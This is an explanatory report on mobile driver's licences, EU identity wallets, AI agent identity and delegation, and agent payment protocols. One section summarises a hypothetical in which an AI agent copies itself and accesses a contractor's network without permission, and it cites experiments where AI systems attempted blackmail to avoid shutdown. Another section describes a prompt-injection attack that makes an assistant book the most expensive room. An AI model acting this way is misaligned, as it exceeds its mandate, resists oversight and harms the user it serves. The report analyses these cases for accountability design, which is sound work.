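Ana did not photograph anything, so Login.gov did not have to judge whether a picture was real. But a valid signature does not show that Ana was the one holding her phone. Biometric Update's *Xcelerate and Socure take $163M Login.gov identity proofing work into mobile IDs* reports that the contractor Socure still runs fraud detection and behavioural analysis on people who use a mobile licence. *Login.gov adds mobile driver’s licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing* (Kimery, 2026) describes the licence as one of several cryptographic, biometric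 and device-based defences that the government is expanding.

An age check works the same way but shares less data. A wine shop's website would request only "over 21", and perhaps a portrait, and Ana's phone would not send her name or address.

### What zero-knowledge proofs add

Selective disclosure hides the fields Ana leaves out, but every site still receives the state's signature, the list of digests and her phone's public key. If these never change, two sites that each learned only "over 21" can compare them and see that they have the same customer. To prevent this, an issuer can load the phone with a batch of single-use copies, each with a different key and signature. The two sites then can't match their records on their own, but the issuer made all the copies and could match them if the sites shared what they received.

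A zero-knowledge proof avoids this because the phone never sends the signature. *Trust but Verify* (2021), a paper on privacy in transport systems, describes such proofs using a public problem x, a secret solution w, and a test C(x, w) that equals 0 when the solution is valid. In an age check, x consists of the state's public key, today's date, the site's random number and the claim "over 21". The secret w is everything Ana's phone would otherwise have sent, and C runs the checks that Login.gov made above. The site learns only that the phone has a w that passes the test.

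States already sign licences with ECDSA, a common signature method that is poorly suited to these proofs. The most efficient older designs for anonymous credentials needed special signatures, so issuers would have had to change their systems. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) describes work at Google and Microsoft that turns existing credentials, including ones signed with ECDSA, into anonymous ones using short proofs that are quick to verify. The state still signs licences as before, and the phone does the extra calculation. Google added its version to Google Wallet in 2025 for age checks.

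Unlinkable proofs would let one willing adult pass the age check for any number of strangers' accounts. A nullifier would prevent this, but the licence contains no suitable secret from which to compute one. The licence number would not work, because a California number is one letter and seven digits, so a computer could try all 260 million possibilities. The DMV also knows the numbers. To support nullifiers, the state would have to let each phone register a secret that the state never sees, and it would then be running much of a personhood credential system.

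### How a licence differs from a personhood credential

Unlike a personhood credential, a driving licence names its holder, and its number stays the same at every site that asks for it.

A state can also withdraw a licence for reasons unrelated to whether the holder is a real person. California's wallet refreshes each licence every 30 days, or sooner after a significant change, and blocks it if the state has suspended or revoked the holder's right to drive. Someone who loses their licence for dangerous driving can therefore no longer use the wallet version to prove that they are over 21.

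If Ana is a citizen of both France and Germany, she may be able to get a wallet from each, since both countries must offer one. She may also qualify for both as a French citizen living in Germany, because *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, from Estonia's information systems authority (RIA), says that states must make wallets available to "citizens and residents". A bank that receives her name and birthday from both wallets will probably notice the match, but a forum that asks only about age will not notice that both wallets belong to the same person.

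In the United States a driving licence depends on residence, so a second nationality makes little difference, but Americans also have more than one issuer. Apple lets users create a separate Digital ID from a US passport, according to MacRumors' *Apple Just Expanded iPhone Driver's License Feature to Arkansas* (2026). A service that accepts both this ID and a mobile driving licence without comparing names could admit the same person twice.

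Whether an undocumented resident can get a mobile driver's licence depends on the state he lives in. California gives driver's licences to people who cannot prove legal status, and its mobile programme requires a valid physical card. Federal rules let states issue mobile licences to people whose cards do not meet REAL ID, the national standard, but airport checkpoints accept only the mobile version of a REAL ID card. Greenberg Traurig's *TSA to Accept Digital IDs from a Number of States* lists citizens, lawful permanent residents and certain other foreign nationals as eligible for a REAL ID card. An undocumented Californian could therefore use a mobile licence to prove his age in a shop but not to pass an airport checkpoint. In a state that requires proof of legal status, he would have no licence to put on his phone. A personhood credential that excluded him would fail at its purpose, because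 he is a person.

A person with two phones can have two working copies of one licence. California had issued about 1.9 million unique mobile licences by June 2026, but its counts for each wallet add up to 2.08 million, so there were roughly 180,000 extra copies, some perhaps in two apps on the same phone. The licence number shows a site that two copies belong to one person, but if the site asks only for age, it receives answers from two phones with different keys, and the owner could lend one to a friend.

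A verifier that knows who its users are can set its own limit on accounts per person. *A Note from Acting Assistant Commissioner Greg Hogan* announced that Login.gov now allows each person only one account at its identity-verified level. The licence supplies the name, but Login.gov has to look for duplicate accounts itself.

### Coverage in the United States

Twenty states and one territory offered mobile licences as of March 2026, making them available to about 71.5 million drivers, according to government figures in MeriTalk's *GSA’s Login.gov Adds Mobile Driver’s Licenses for Identity Verification*. *Mobile driver's licenses now widely accepted at Login-dot-gov for ID verification* (Will, 2026) reports a government count of 8 million users, or about one eligible driver in nine.

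The number of people who hold mobile driver's licences is uncertain. Login.gov's help page gives 4.5 million, which may be out of date, since the OpenID Foundation's *Adoption now and ahead mDL Day voices of the future panel* put the total above 5 million in July 2025. Biometric Update's *Socure adds Google, Samsung mDL verification after US regulatory guidance* reports more than 8 million active licences from 21 states, but also quotes a market research firm's estimate of 21.7 million for 2025. The 8 million figure is more believable because it is closer to the government's.

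More states are slowly adopting mobile licences. Virginia and Oklahoma recently added their licences to Apple Wallet. In *Apple Wallet driver's licenses coming to three new states soon*, Christoffel (2026) expected three more states to follow. North Carolina has promised a state wallet for December 2026. California's programme is still legally a pilot, and the legislature has capped it at 15% of licensed drivers.

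Holders can use a mobile driver's licence at more than 250 airports but at far fewer places online. Uber and the car-sharing service Turo accept it through Apple Wallet, and California's community colleges accept the state's wallet to reduce financial aid fraud. Federal guidance now allows banks to use such credentials to identify customers. The standards institute NIST was still taking comments on its advice to banks until 20 December, according to its *Digital Identities*.

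Acceptance also depends on the app that holds the licence. Login.gov accepts licences from Google Wallet and Samsung Wallet but not yet from Apple Wallet or California's own app. In June those two wallets held 146,000 of California's 2.08 million mobile licence copies, or 7%. Login.gov plans to add other wallets, which would help far more people in California alone than signing up another small state would. California's own app did not yet support the ISO standard for online use, and the California DMV planned to add support once demand was clearer.

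### The European deadline

Each EU member state must provide at least one wallet by 24 December 2026. Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) explains that certain private services must accept wallets by 24 December 2027. Under the regulation, this duty applies to services that must already use strong authentication, in fields such as banking, energy and telecoms, but the smallest firms are exempt. Very large online platforms and public bodies have separate rules.

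Several countries will miss the first deadline or meet it with a limited product. The table combines the Romanian plans above with two Biometric Update articles, *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe’s rollout picture remains uneven* (September) and *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’*.

| Country | Reported position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Italy, France, Finland | Furthest along, adapting existing apps or wallets |
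| Croatia | Slightly behind them |
| Greece, Slovakia | Private testing |
| Germany | Launch planned for 2 January 2027, with about 40 partners |
| Romania | Beta on 22 December 2026, public launch on 14 January 2027 |
| Sweden | 2028 at the earliest |

As of 26 October, *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), a tracker kept by the wallet vendor iGrant, listed 3 wallets in production, 8 in public pilots and 22 in closed pilots. It covers 37 jurisdictions, some of them outside the EU.

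A wallet may launch before it has its formal security certificate. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* reported in November that the Commission's public list showed no national wallet as certified. Jon Ølnes of the identity company Signicat told the outlet that some wallets might not meet all the certification requirements until late 2027. Fred Slikker of Digidentity, another identity company, expected no fines on the first day and said services seemed ready to wait for the system to mature.

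### Who can see where people show their licence?

Civil liberties groups worry that a digital licence could give the state a record of where people go. The ISO standard includes an optional interface that lets the device reading a licence contact the issuing authority (ISO, 2025). If a bar or website uses that interface, the state learns who checked the licence and when. In June 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and others called on governments to leave such "phone home" functions out of digital identity systems.

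Designers usually respond with the approach in Ana's example, where the verifier checks a signature and never contacts the state. California's DMV says its system keeps it from knowing where people use their licences. It also reports that an outside firm found that its wallet met privacy criteria that the ACLU, the EFF and the Electronic Privacy Information Center submitted to the federal government in 2021. That is useful evidence, but the evaluation covered only the DMV's own app, and 55% of California's copies are in wallets from Apple, Google and Samsung.

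A verifier that does not contact the state may not learn at once that the state has cancelled a licence. If a thief keeps a stolen phone offline, the licence on it remains valid until its current signature expires. Shorter validity periods reduce this risk but require each phone to contact the issuer more often. The issuer can then see that the phone is active, but not where its owner shows the licence.

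European rules bar issuers from tracking or profiling users and require wallets to include a dashboard showing users who has received their data, according to Antena 3's *Actele tale, într-o singură aplicație*. In the same report, Thomas Lohninger of the digital rights group epicenter.works argues that people should also be able to refuse a request or share only part of what a service asks for. He has separately warned that keeping everything on one phone creates a single point of failure.

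Another concern is over-identification. Mediafax's *Portofelul digital al UE ajunge pe telefoanele europenilor* describes the fear that organisations will start asking for official identification where they never needed it, because asking has become so easy. Selective disclosure does not resolve this, because a website that starts asking visitors for proof of age has added a check, however little information it receives. The European regulation partly addresses the concern by forbidding services to refuse pseudonyms unless the law requires them to identify the user.

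### People without a phone or the right papers

Digital licences exclude people who don't have a suitable phone or whose state doesn't issue them. The main safeguard is to keep the older documents valid. California law forbids anyone to require pilot participants to use the mobile version, or to give preferential service to people who use it. Under that law, showing a phone to a police officer is also not consent to a search. In Estonia people can still use their identity cards, and Legal 500 notes that EU law forbids disadvantaging people who don't use a digital wallet.

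California has also developed a paper document for disaster victims who have lost both their card and their phone. It carries a signed code that an official can scan, and lasts 60 days. But the applicant must already have a valid licence or identity card on record, so it doesn't help people who never had one.

These protections are strongly worded, but a website could still approve people with mobile licences in a minute and leave everyone else waiting days for a manual review. The website would probably say the difference was technically necessary, and a court would have to decide whether it was preferential service.

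### Can an optional licence bind anyone?

Login.gov describes the mobile licence as an additional option, and an applicant can still photograph a physical card. Maryland MVA's *Acceptance of Maryland Mobile Identification Cards and Mobile Driver Licenses* (2026) similarly tells businesses that they "may" accept the state's version. An attacker facing several routes will pick the cheapest. If c_photo is the cost of getting past the photograph check and c_mobile the cost of getting past the licence check, the attacker pays

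min(c_photo, c_mobile)

which can never be more than c_photo. Adding a very secure second route therefore does not raise the attacker's cost at all, and would lower it if the new route turned out to have a flaw.

The European duty to accept wallets applies only to services. From the end of 2027, a bank covered by the duty will have to accept a wallet from a customer who offers one, but the customer can still choose another method of identification.

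Even an optional mobile licence could indirectly make fraud harder, by leaving staff fewer other applications to check. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 applications a day and has the staff to examine 100 of them closely. If one applicant in nine uses a mobile licence, about 890 applications still arrive by the old route, and the staff can examine only 11% of them. If nine in ten use it, only 100 arrive that way, and the staff can examine them all. A ring of five people filing hundreds of claims in other people's names could keep going in the first case but might have to give up in the second. This effect depends on high adoption and on the office spending the time it saves on the remaining applications.

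Making the mobile licence compulsory would achieve this sooner, but at present it would exclude most Americans. The office could instead make the alternative equally strict, for example by asking people without a mobile licence to bring their plastic card to a counter. This would burden people who live far from an office, but it would burden five people trying to pass as hundreds much more.

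## Tying an AI agent to the person or company behind it

Anyone who wants to identify an AI agent must first decide what to identify, because an agent has nothing comparable to the face on a driving licence. Suppose Ana asks an AI assistant to book a train on the rail company's website. The company might want to know which model produced the request, which running copy of the software sent it, whose account it came from, or which task Ana approved.

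*AI Identity* separates four kinds of agent identity. The table below adds ordinary accounts to them.

| What the check identifies | Usual identifier | How long it lasts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | A hash of its weights, the numbers that training produced | Until someone retrains it | Who is using it, since thousands of customers may share one model |
| The configured agent | A description of its instructions and tools | A session or a task | Whether the operator has since changed them |
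| The running copy | A short-lived certificate for one process | As long as the process runs | What the process will do next |
| The account | A password or an API key, a secret string that lets a program use a service | Until someone changes it | Which of several agents is using it |
| The approved task | A signed grant from a principal | Until the grant expires | Whether the agent is doing what the principal wanted |

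Developers can already tell running copies of an agent apart fairly well. Under a standard called SPIFFE, software on the host machine inspects a process before giving it a certificate, checking, for example, which program image it started from and which cloud account it runs under. A rogue process on the same machine therefore can't get another process's certificate just by asking for it. The rail company, however, cares less about which process is running than about Ana, the person behind it.

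Operators can also publish descriptions of their agents. In Google's Agent2Agent protocol, an agent card lists an agent's name, address, skills and login requirements. The operator may sign the card, which shows that nobody has altered it, but no third party checks that its contents are true. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites, so a site can tell them from an impostor's, but the signature doesn't show which ChatGPT customer sent the agent.

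*AI Identity* cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. When agents share a key, their actions all appear under that key, so nobody can tell from the log which agent deleted a file.

Safety researchers call the broader aim traceable identity. Each agent should have a unique, verifiable identifier and credentials that are limited in scope, expire, and can't be passed on. Others can then check who they are dealing with, work out afterwards who was responsible for an act, and find the right agent to stop if something goes wrong.

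### Which human, and which AI?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) divides AI identity into two kinds. Thin identity connects an AI's action to a human principal. Thick identity distinguishes AI agents from one another as lasting actors with coherent goals.

Their example is set in 2030, when a user lets Claude improve a slow home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a GPT-based service and brings in a cluster of cheap Qwen agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The approval came from a "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" that nobody claims, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

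With thin identity, investigators could find out whose agent approved the connection, much as banks' know-your-customer rules link a payment to a person. Arbel and colleagues expect people to resist it. Anyone who uses agents risks liability for what the agents do, so even well-meaning users have some reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace. Starting another copy of a model is also far easier than stealing someone's identity or setting up a company.

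They want thick identity too, because punishing principals will often fail. A principal may be abroad, penniless or dead, and even a careful one can't monitor every decision an agent makes. They compare this to a legal system that could punish Walmart for an employee's killing spree but not the employee, who was in the best position to prevent it. So they think courts should be able to penalise an AI agent directly, for instance by taking money it needs for its goals. That works only if the penalty reaches the agent that did the wrong.

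The proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. Every official act must carry the company's digital certificate, so the ownership record provides thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to emerge over time. AI managers would need the company's money and computing power, so they would share control only with AIs that had the same goals, and companies that chose badly would run out of resources.

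The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki earlier argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because he expected them to be useful mainly for crime. Arbel and colleagues answer that an A-corp would make crime harder by requiring identifiable human owners. This is a good answer for thin identity. The argument for thick identity is more speculative because it depends on AI agents having goals stable enough for fines to change their behaviour. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown, but these show only that AIs can pursue unwanted goals, not that fines would deter them.

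For a small group that intends harm, thin identity matters more because the group's agents are following orders, and the people who gave those orders can be punished if someone can find them.

### From approval to revocation

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for AI systems. Arbel and colleagues cite this approach as one that could solve the thin problem but not the thick one. *Position* (South et al., 2025) argues that delegation should be a priority in governing agents, and that developers should build it on existing login systems so that it works with today's web.

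Suppose Ana wants her assistant to book two train tickets. Someone first has to verify Ana. She signs in to her account at the rail company, which may have checked her identity card or only her email address. If it checked only her email address, her delegation to the assistant can be traced only to that address.

Ana then approves a grant that names her and the assistant. It sets a scope (search for trains and book seats), a limit (two tickets, €150 in total) and an expiry (midnight on Friday). In a common arrangement, an authorisation server records her approval, signs a token containing these terms, and gives it to the assistant, so Ana doesn't sign the grant with a key of her own.

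The assistant presents the token when it makes a booking. Anyone who copies a simple token can use it. A safer kind is tied to a private key that the assistant uses to sign each request, much as Ana's phone signed its exchange with Login.gov.

The rail company checks the token's signature, scope and expiry, and whether what remains of the €150 covers the tickets. It then logs which agent acted, for whom, and under which grant.

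On Wednesday Ana revokes the grant. If the rail company looked only at the expiry date, the assistant could keep booking until Friday. The company therefore has to check with the authorisation server that the grant is still valid, or the server has to send an alert. A standard called CAEP provides for such alerts.

Much of this relies on two older standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth and lets a service identify who has signed in. "Log in with Google" buttons typically use both. An extension for agents identifies Ana and the assistant in separate fields of the token, so the log shows that the assistant made the booking on Ana's behalf.

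OAuth is designed for cases where a person is present to approve access, and where access passes in a single step from the user to one application. Agents often act hours after the user has left. Another extension, CIBA, handles this by sending an approval request to Ana's phone. This works for a few important decisions, but if the assistant needed approval a hundred times a day, Ana would probably start approving everything without reading it.

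### What NIST proposes

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, proposes a project to show how organisations can apply such standards to agents. The project would build example systems from commercial products and publish a guide to them. The systems would distinguish agents from human users, control what each agent can access, link it to a specific user, log its actions and track where its data and prompts came from.

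The candidate standards include OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE, and SCIM, which automates creating and removing accounts across systems. The possible test cases are agents that help office staff, analyse security information, or develop software.

The paper is mainly a request for advice, and comments closed on 2 April 2026. One hard question is how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. Another is how to tie an agent's actions to a human's authorisation so that nobody can plausibly deny them later.

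Booth and colleagues limit the first project to agents inside organisations and exclude external agents from untrusted sources. This is a sensible start because a company can require credentials from every agent it runs. But the project doesn't cover the agents of a hostile small group, which would come from outside.

### AgentKit and World ID for Agents

World's approach lets a service check that a human is behind an agent without learning the human's name. The company announced AgentKit on 17 March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *World and Coinbase Turn AI Agents Into Trusted Shoppers*. This set of tools lets someone with a World ID delegate that ID to an agent. World developed it with the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase as an extension to x402, a protocol that programs use to pay websites.

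Browserbase, which rents out web browsers for agents to use, describes the steps in its documentation. The operator passes the one-time Orb check, then registers the address of the agent's cryptocurrency wallet in AgentBook, a program on World's blockchain. When the agent uses that wallet, a website can confirm that a unique human is behind it. According to World, quoted in Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility*, websites need this assurance "without needing to know who that human is".

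The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity launches AgentKit for AI agents* reports that Tools for Humanity's chief product officer compared this to giving someone power of attorney. The comparison gives AgentKit too much credit, because a power of attorney names the person who grants it and usually sets out what the attorney may do. AgentKit's proof doesn't name anyone, and registering a wallet doesn't show whether Ana approved a €150 train journey or a €15,000 watch. A shop that needs to know what she approved still needs a grant like the one above.

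World later extended AgentKit to people who use agents such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. According to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans*, users connect their proof through an interface called ToolRouter, generate an API key and link it to the agent. Anyone who copied the key might also be able to use it, unless the service checked something else as well.

In October 2026 World launched a package for banks. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that it combines liveness checks, cryptographic credentials and agent verification. Webrazzi's *Sam Altman'ın World'ünden bankalara özel kimlik doğrulama çözümü* (2026) links the launch to the name World ID for Agents. Banks must identify their customers by name, so an anonymous proof could add to their existing checks but not replace them.

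### One human with a thousand agents

A person may register several agents with AgentKit, and a platform can recognise that they all belong to the same person, according to U.Today's *World Launches AgentKit Beta to Bring Human Identity Verification to AI Agents*. The platform can then set limits per human instead of per agent. Suppose a concert site allows four tickets per buyer. Five people with two hundred agents each can buy 4,000 tickets if the site counts each agent as a buyer, but only 20 if it counts humans. Under the per-human limit, a group that planned to resell thousands of tickets would have to give up or find other people's credentials.

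World gives a similar example from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where a few people used large numbers of agents to promote cryptocurrency tokens and distort engagement figures. Limiting each human to one vote would have made this much harder. Small payments alone would not have, because one operator can fund many agents.

As with nullifiers, sites can count Ana's agents across the web only if every site receives the same marker for her, which would also let them track her. Her payments may make her traceable anyway, since x402 transactions can leave a public record.

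Ana could also sell the wallet's private key, as she could sell a personhood credential, and the buyer could then run agents under her proof.

### An agent that hires other agents

Suppose Ana's assistant gives part of the trip to a travel company's agent, which hires a third agent to compare prices. Security engineers want each agent in such a chain to receive no more authority than the one before it. If P₀ is the set of actions Ana allowed and Pₖ is the set that the kth agent receives, the rule is

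P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ P₃

where ⊇ means "contains everything in". No agent can then take a kind of action that Ana did not allow.

The rule limits each grant but not the total. If the assistant has a €150 limit and gives ten sub-agents €150 each, no single grant is wider than Ana's, but together they can spend €1,500. To prevent this, either the assistant has to divide its limit among them, or the services have to count all their spending against Ana's original grant. A single rail company can easily keep that count, but it is difficult to keep across ten companies.

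*AI Identity* reports that no deployed protocol can prove cryptographically which human authorised an act at the third or fourth step of such a chain. Services also describe permissions differently, so a computer may not be able to tell whether "manage bookings" at one company is narrower than "edit itinerary" at another. Know-your-agent checks don't solve this, because approving Ana's assistant doesn't constrain the agents it hires. Most firms also can't fully monitor the later steps, since only 24.4% of organisations in the survey mentioned above had full visibility of communication between agents.

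A limit per person can also fail when one agent hires another. Suppose Ana's assistant hires an agent that Ben runs, and a concert site counts the purchase against Ben's World ID. Ana has used Ben's allowance. By hiring agents from fifty operators, she could use fifty people's allowances without forging or buying a credential. To prevent this, the site would have to count the purchase against the person at the start of the chain, but current protocols can't prove who that is.

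A cautious service could accept only agents that hold a grant directly from their principal. That would keep responsibility clear but rule out much of the subcontracting that makes agents useful.

### An agent whose model changes

If Ana's assistant switches to a different model, its token and wallet keep working. The switch hardly matters for tracing, because Ana is still the principal. Such a switch matters more to a hospital that tested a scheduling agent before giving it access to patients' appointments.

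*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an agent's program as its identity. The owner records a short cryptographic fingerprint of the program on a blockchain. When the agent runs, it produces a zero-knowledge proof that this exact program carried out the computation. A hospital checking the agent compares the proof with the recorded fingerprint without seeing the code, and the check fails if someone has substituted another program. The design also checks the operator's biometrics, so that only the registered owner can activate the agent.

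Lin and colleagues built a prototype that verifies a proof in milliseconds, but producing such a proof generally takes far more computation. Every routine update changes the fingerprint, so the agent must be registered again. If the agent sends its queries to a model on another company's servers, a fingerprint of the agent's own program does not cover that model.

The method can detect changes to a program after approval, but it can't show that the approved program was safe, so five people planning a fraud would register the fraudulent program from the start.

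### An agent that shows no credential

At Browserbase, an agent that pays through x402 without an AgentKit proof still gets a standard browser. With the proof, it can use a "Verified" browser that bot-protection companies recognise. Customers can avoid the AgentKit check by opening an account, using ordinary API keys, and getting Verified browsers through a paid plan.

A stricter website could refuse every agent that lacks a credential, but it would first have to recognise the agent. An agent using an ordinary browser can look like a human visitor if the site's bot detection fails. A rule that applies only to agents therefore gives dishonest operators a reason to pass their agents off as people. To prevent this, the site would also have to make human visitors prove that they are human.

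Strict rules also burden honest users. *AI Identity* warns that employees whose useful agents lack company credentials may move them to unapproved services, where the company keeps no logs. Large firms can afford staff to manage credentials, while hobbyists and open-source projects often can't. Refusing every agent that lacks credentials therefore sorts agents partly by their owners' resources rather than by trustworthiness. One proposed compromise is to demand strong credentials only for risky actions. A rail site might let any agent read the timetable but require a grant before an agent cancels a ticket.

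### The gaps in today's standards

*AI Identity* finds five gaps in existing standards. They concern an agent's intent, authority passed along a chain, the integrity of an agent's identity, the monitoring and enforcement of rules, and the cost of the checks.

Intent is the hardest to verify. Suppose a hotel's web page contains hidden text telling Ana's assistant to book the most expensive room. This is a prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material an agent reads. The assistant's token is still valid and its program is unchanged, so it passes every identity check. A spending limit would reduce the damage, but if the room costs less than the limit, the hotel can't tell this booking from one Ana wanted.

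The same attack exposes the integrity gap, because someone else now directs an agent that carries Ana's credentials. Copying is also part of that gap. A secure chip can confirm which program is running on one machine, which makes copying more expensive. But it doesn't prove that only one such agent exists, because an operator can set up the same program on many machines.

Overconfidence partly explains the monitoring gap. Organisations in the survey reported 82% confidence that they could govern their agents, but on average they monitored or secured only 47.1% of them. More monitoring would reduce privacy, because a log of when and where agents presented credentials can reveal a good deal about a business even if zero-knowledge proofs hide what the credentials contain.

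The number of checks is also large. One analysis of company systems found 144 machine identities for every human one, counting ordinary software as well as AI agents. A small delay on each check could add up, and *AI Identity* lists measuring this overhead among the research still to do.

It concludes that more engineering alone will not close any of the five gaps. That conclusion is convincing for intent, since a signature can't show whether an agent's reasoning has gone wrong, but less so for chains of delegation, where much of the problem is that companies have not agreed on a common format.

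### A limit on agents is not accountability

Like a personhood credential, AgentKit lets a site limit or block the person behind an agent, but a customer who has lost €5,000 to that agent can't use AgentKit to find out whom to sue.

A grant from Ana's named account, by contrast, can link a thousand agents to her but doesn't limit how many she runs. The account may also belong to a company, and Arbel and colleagues note that people already hide behind subsidiaries of subsidiaries. A service that accepts a company as principal may know the company's name but not which human is in charge.

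A system could combine privacy with accountability if a trusted institution knew the user's name and the shop did not. In Lin and colleagues' design, an approved institution checks the user's identity and issues a credential. The user then proves, without revealing their name, that they passed the check. If the institution can match the credential to its customer records, a court could order it to identify the user. But Ana has to trust the institution with the link between her credential and her name, and World designed its system to avoid keeping such a link.

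Identifying the person or company behind an agent doesn't settle who pays when the agent causes a loss. *AI Identity* reports that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents. If Ana's assistant books a €900 ticket when her signed grant limits it to €150, a court may have to decide whether Ana, the assistant's developer or the rail company must bear the loss. The grant would be useful evidence because it shows that Ana set the limit and that the rail company could have checked it.

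## How agents pay, with and without an identity check

When a customer disputes a card payment, somebody has to bear the loss, so payment companies need to know who authorised an agent's purchase. Under rules from Visa, Mastercard and others, an approved agent signs its requests and carries proof of what its user allowed. But an agent can pay without a card or bank account, from a software wallet with no identity check. A small group can choose either route, so the card checks limit it only where the wallet is a poor substitute.

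### One purchase over a card network

Suppose Ana tells her assistant to buy running shoes for at most €120 from either of two shops. Visa's published rules mainly cover how a shop recognises the assistant, while Mastercard's mainly cover how Ana's instructions reach the network. The steps below draw on both, although a real purchase would use only one network.

The company that runs the assistant first has to register it and list its public key in a directory, where shops and networks can fetch the key. Both networks require this, according to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*. Visa also keeps a registry of the agents it has approved.

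Ana then signs her instructions. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification, divides the authority to buy among several signed statements. Each one names the key that must sign the next, so a shop or network can trace the agent's authority back to Ana.

| Who signs | What the statement contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The institution that vouches for Ana's card | Her email address, the card's last four digits, her phone's public key | About a year |
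| Ana's phone | Her limits on price, items and shops, and the assistant's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| The assistant, to the network | The final payment details | About five minutes |
| The assistant, to the shop | The final basket | About five minutes |

Selective disclosure, which mobile licences also use, hides the basket from the payment network and the payment details from the shop. Both of the assistant's statements contain the same hash of the checkout, so the assistant can't show the shop one basket and send the network a payment for another.

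When the assistant visits a shop, it signs its request. Under Visa's rules, the assistant indicates whether it is there to browse or buy and whether Ana already has an account with the shop, and it can also send her payment details, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the shop should rebuild a string of text from parts of the request and test the signature against the agent's public key. The test fails if anyone has altered those parts on the way. A company that filters the shop's traffic can run the test for the shop.

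When the assistant tries to pay, the network checks that Ana's phone signed the instructions, that the assistant holds the key she named, and that the amount and the shop are within her limits. The bank that issued her card then approves or refuses the payment, as it would any other.

If Ana is present, she can confirm the exact basket and price herself. Her statement is then valid for about 15 minutes, and the assistant has nothing left to decide.

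The network can enforce a price limit or a list of shops, but it treats a product's brand, colour and size as background information. An assistant that buys the wrong size for €110 from an approved shop therefore passes every check. The specification leaves disputes for others to settle, so the signatures are only evidence for whoever decides. It also doesn't cover how institutions enrol cardholders. If a thief enrolled Ana's card on his own phone, all the later signatures would be valid and the record would point to Ana.

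Like Ana's grant to her train-booking assistant, the chain links each purchase to a person, normally one a bank has identified, but it doesn't limit how many agents that person runs.

### Google's and Ant's protocols

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) also focuses on the user's permission. Ant International (2025), a payments company and AP2 launch partner, describes it as an open set of rules for how agents transact with their users' authorisation.

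Ant released its own Agentic Mobile Protocol in April 2026 for mobile wallets and apps that combine payments with other services. Ant International says the protocol can settle payments as small as $0.000001 between agents, far too small for a card. The protocol also gives each agent a trust rating that determines how much the agent may do on its own. A rating that changes with behaviour could catch an agent that starts misbehaving after registration, which a one-time check would miss. But the rating method is proprietary, so a developer whose agent scores badly may struggle to find out why.

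### What the three companies agreed in September

On 10 September 2026 Ant International, Mastercard and Visa (2026) announced that they had begun work on a know-your-agent framework to help networks, wallets and marketplaces identify agents across each other's systems. Without such a framework, an agent that works with all three companies has to satisfy three sets of rules. The German trade publication etailment reports that an agent vetted in one network should find it easier to enter the others.

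The companies named three kinds of check:

- Each agent should belong to a validated operator, such as a cardholder or a company, so that others can trace its activity.
- Agents should meet common certification requirements for security and behaviour.
- Networks should keep monitoring agents after admitting them, using identity and transaction data.

The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) reports that each company will keep its own approval and risk-management processes. Mastercard would therefore not have to accept an agent that Visa had approved.

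The work will run through BuildFin.ai, an industry platform convened by Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore. In July 2026 the platform published a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), which describes controls on agents while they operate. The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks* reports that the new framework builds on SAFR and covers payment systems in Singapore.

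Controls during operation can catch problems that the initial approval misses, because an approved agent can later switch models or follow instructions hidden in a web page. For example, a monitor could stop a shopping assistant that suddenly made forty payments a minute, even if its credentials were still valid.

The companies have not published a specification or timetable, or named a body to issue certificates. Citing the trade site Forkast, etailment adds that the announcement does not address liability or disputes over mistaken purchases. European consumer law partly answers these questions. Händlerbund, a German retailers' association, believes that an agent's order counts as the user's own and that consumers keep their right to withdraw from the purchase. Ana could then return the wrong shoes, but this right would be of little use if someone had hijacked her assistant and bought from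 a fraudster who then disappeared.

Agents are already shopping. Visa reported its first live agent transactions in Europe in July 2026, with more than 30 banks taking part. The three companies have not said whether or when their framework will apply there.

### What would certification cost a small developer?

A common certificate has no price yet, because nobody has been appointed to issue it. Visa's developer page lists independent developers among those who may use its protocol and mentions no fee. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* provides free sample code for a shop, an agent and a small registry, so a developer can try the whole exchange on one computer, but joining Visa's real registry requires Visa's approval.

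Even without a fee, the developer has to prepare for the review, fix whatever it finds and perhaps repeat it after a major change. Most of this cost does not depend on how many purchases the agent makes. If each approval costs F, and an agent needs approval from n networks and makes N purchases, the cost per purchase is

nF/N

In an invented example, each approval costs $5,000 and an agent needs approval from three networks, for a total of $15,000. A developer whose agent makes 10,000 purchases pays $1.50 per purchase, while a large platform with ten million purchases pays 0.15 cents. Mutual recognition would help the small developer most if a single approval covered all three networks, but the companies have promised only to make the second and third approvals easier.

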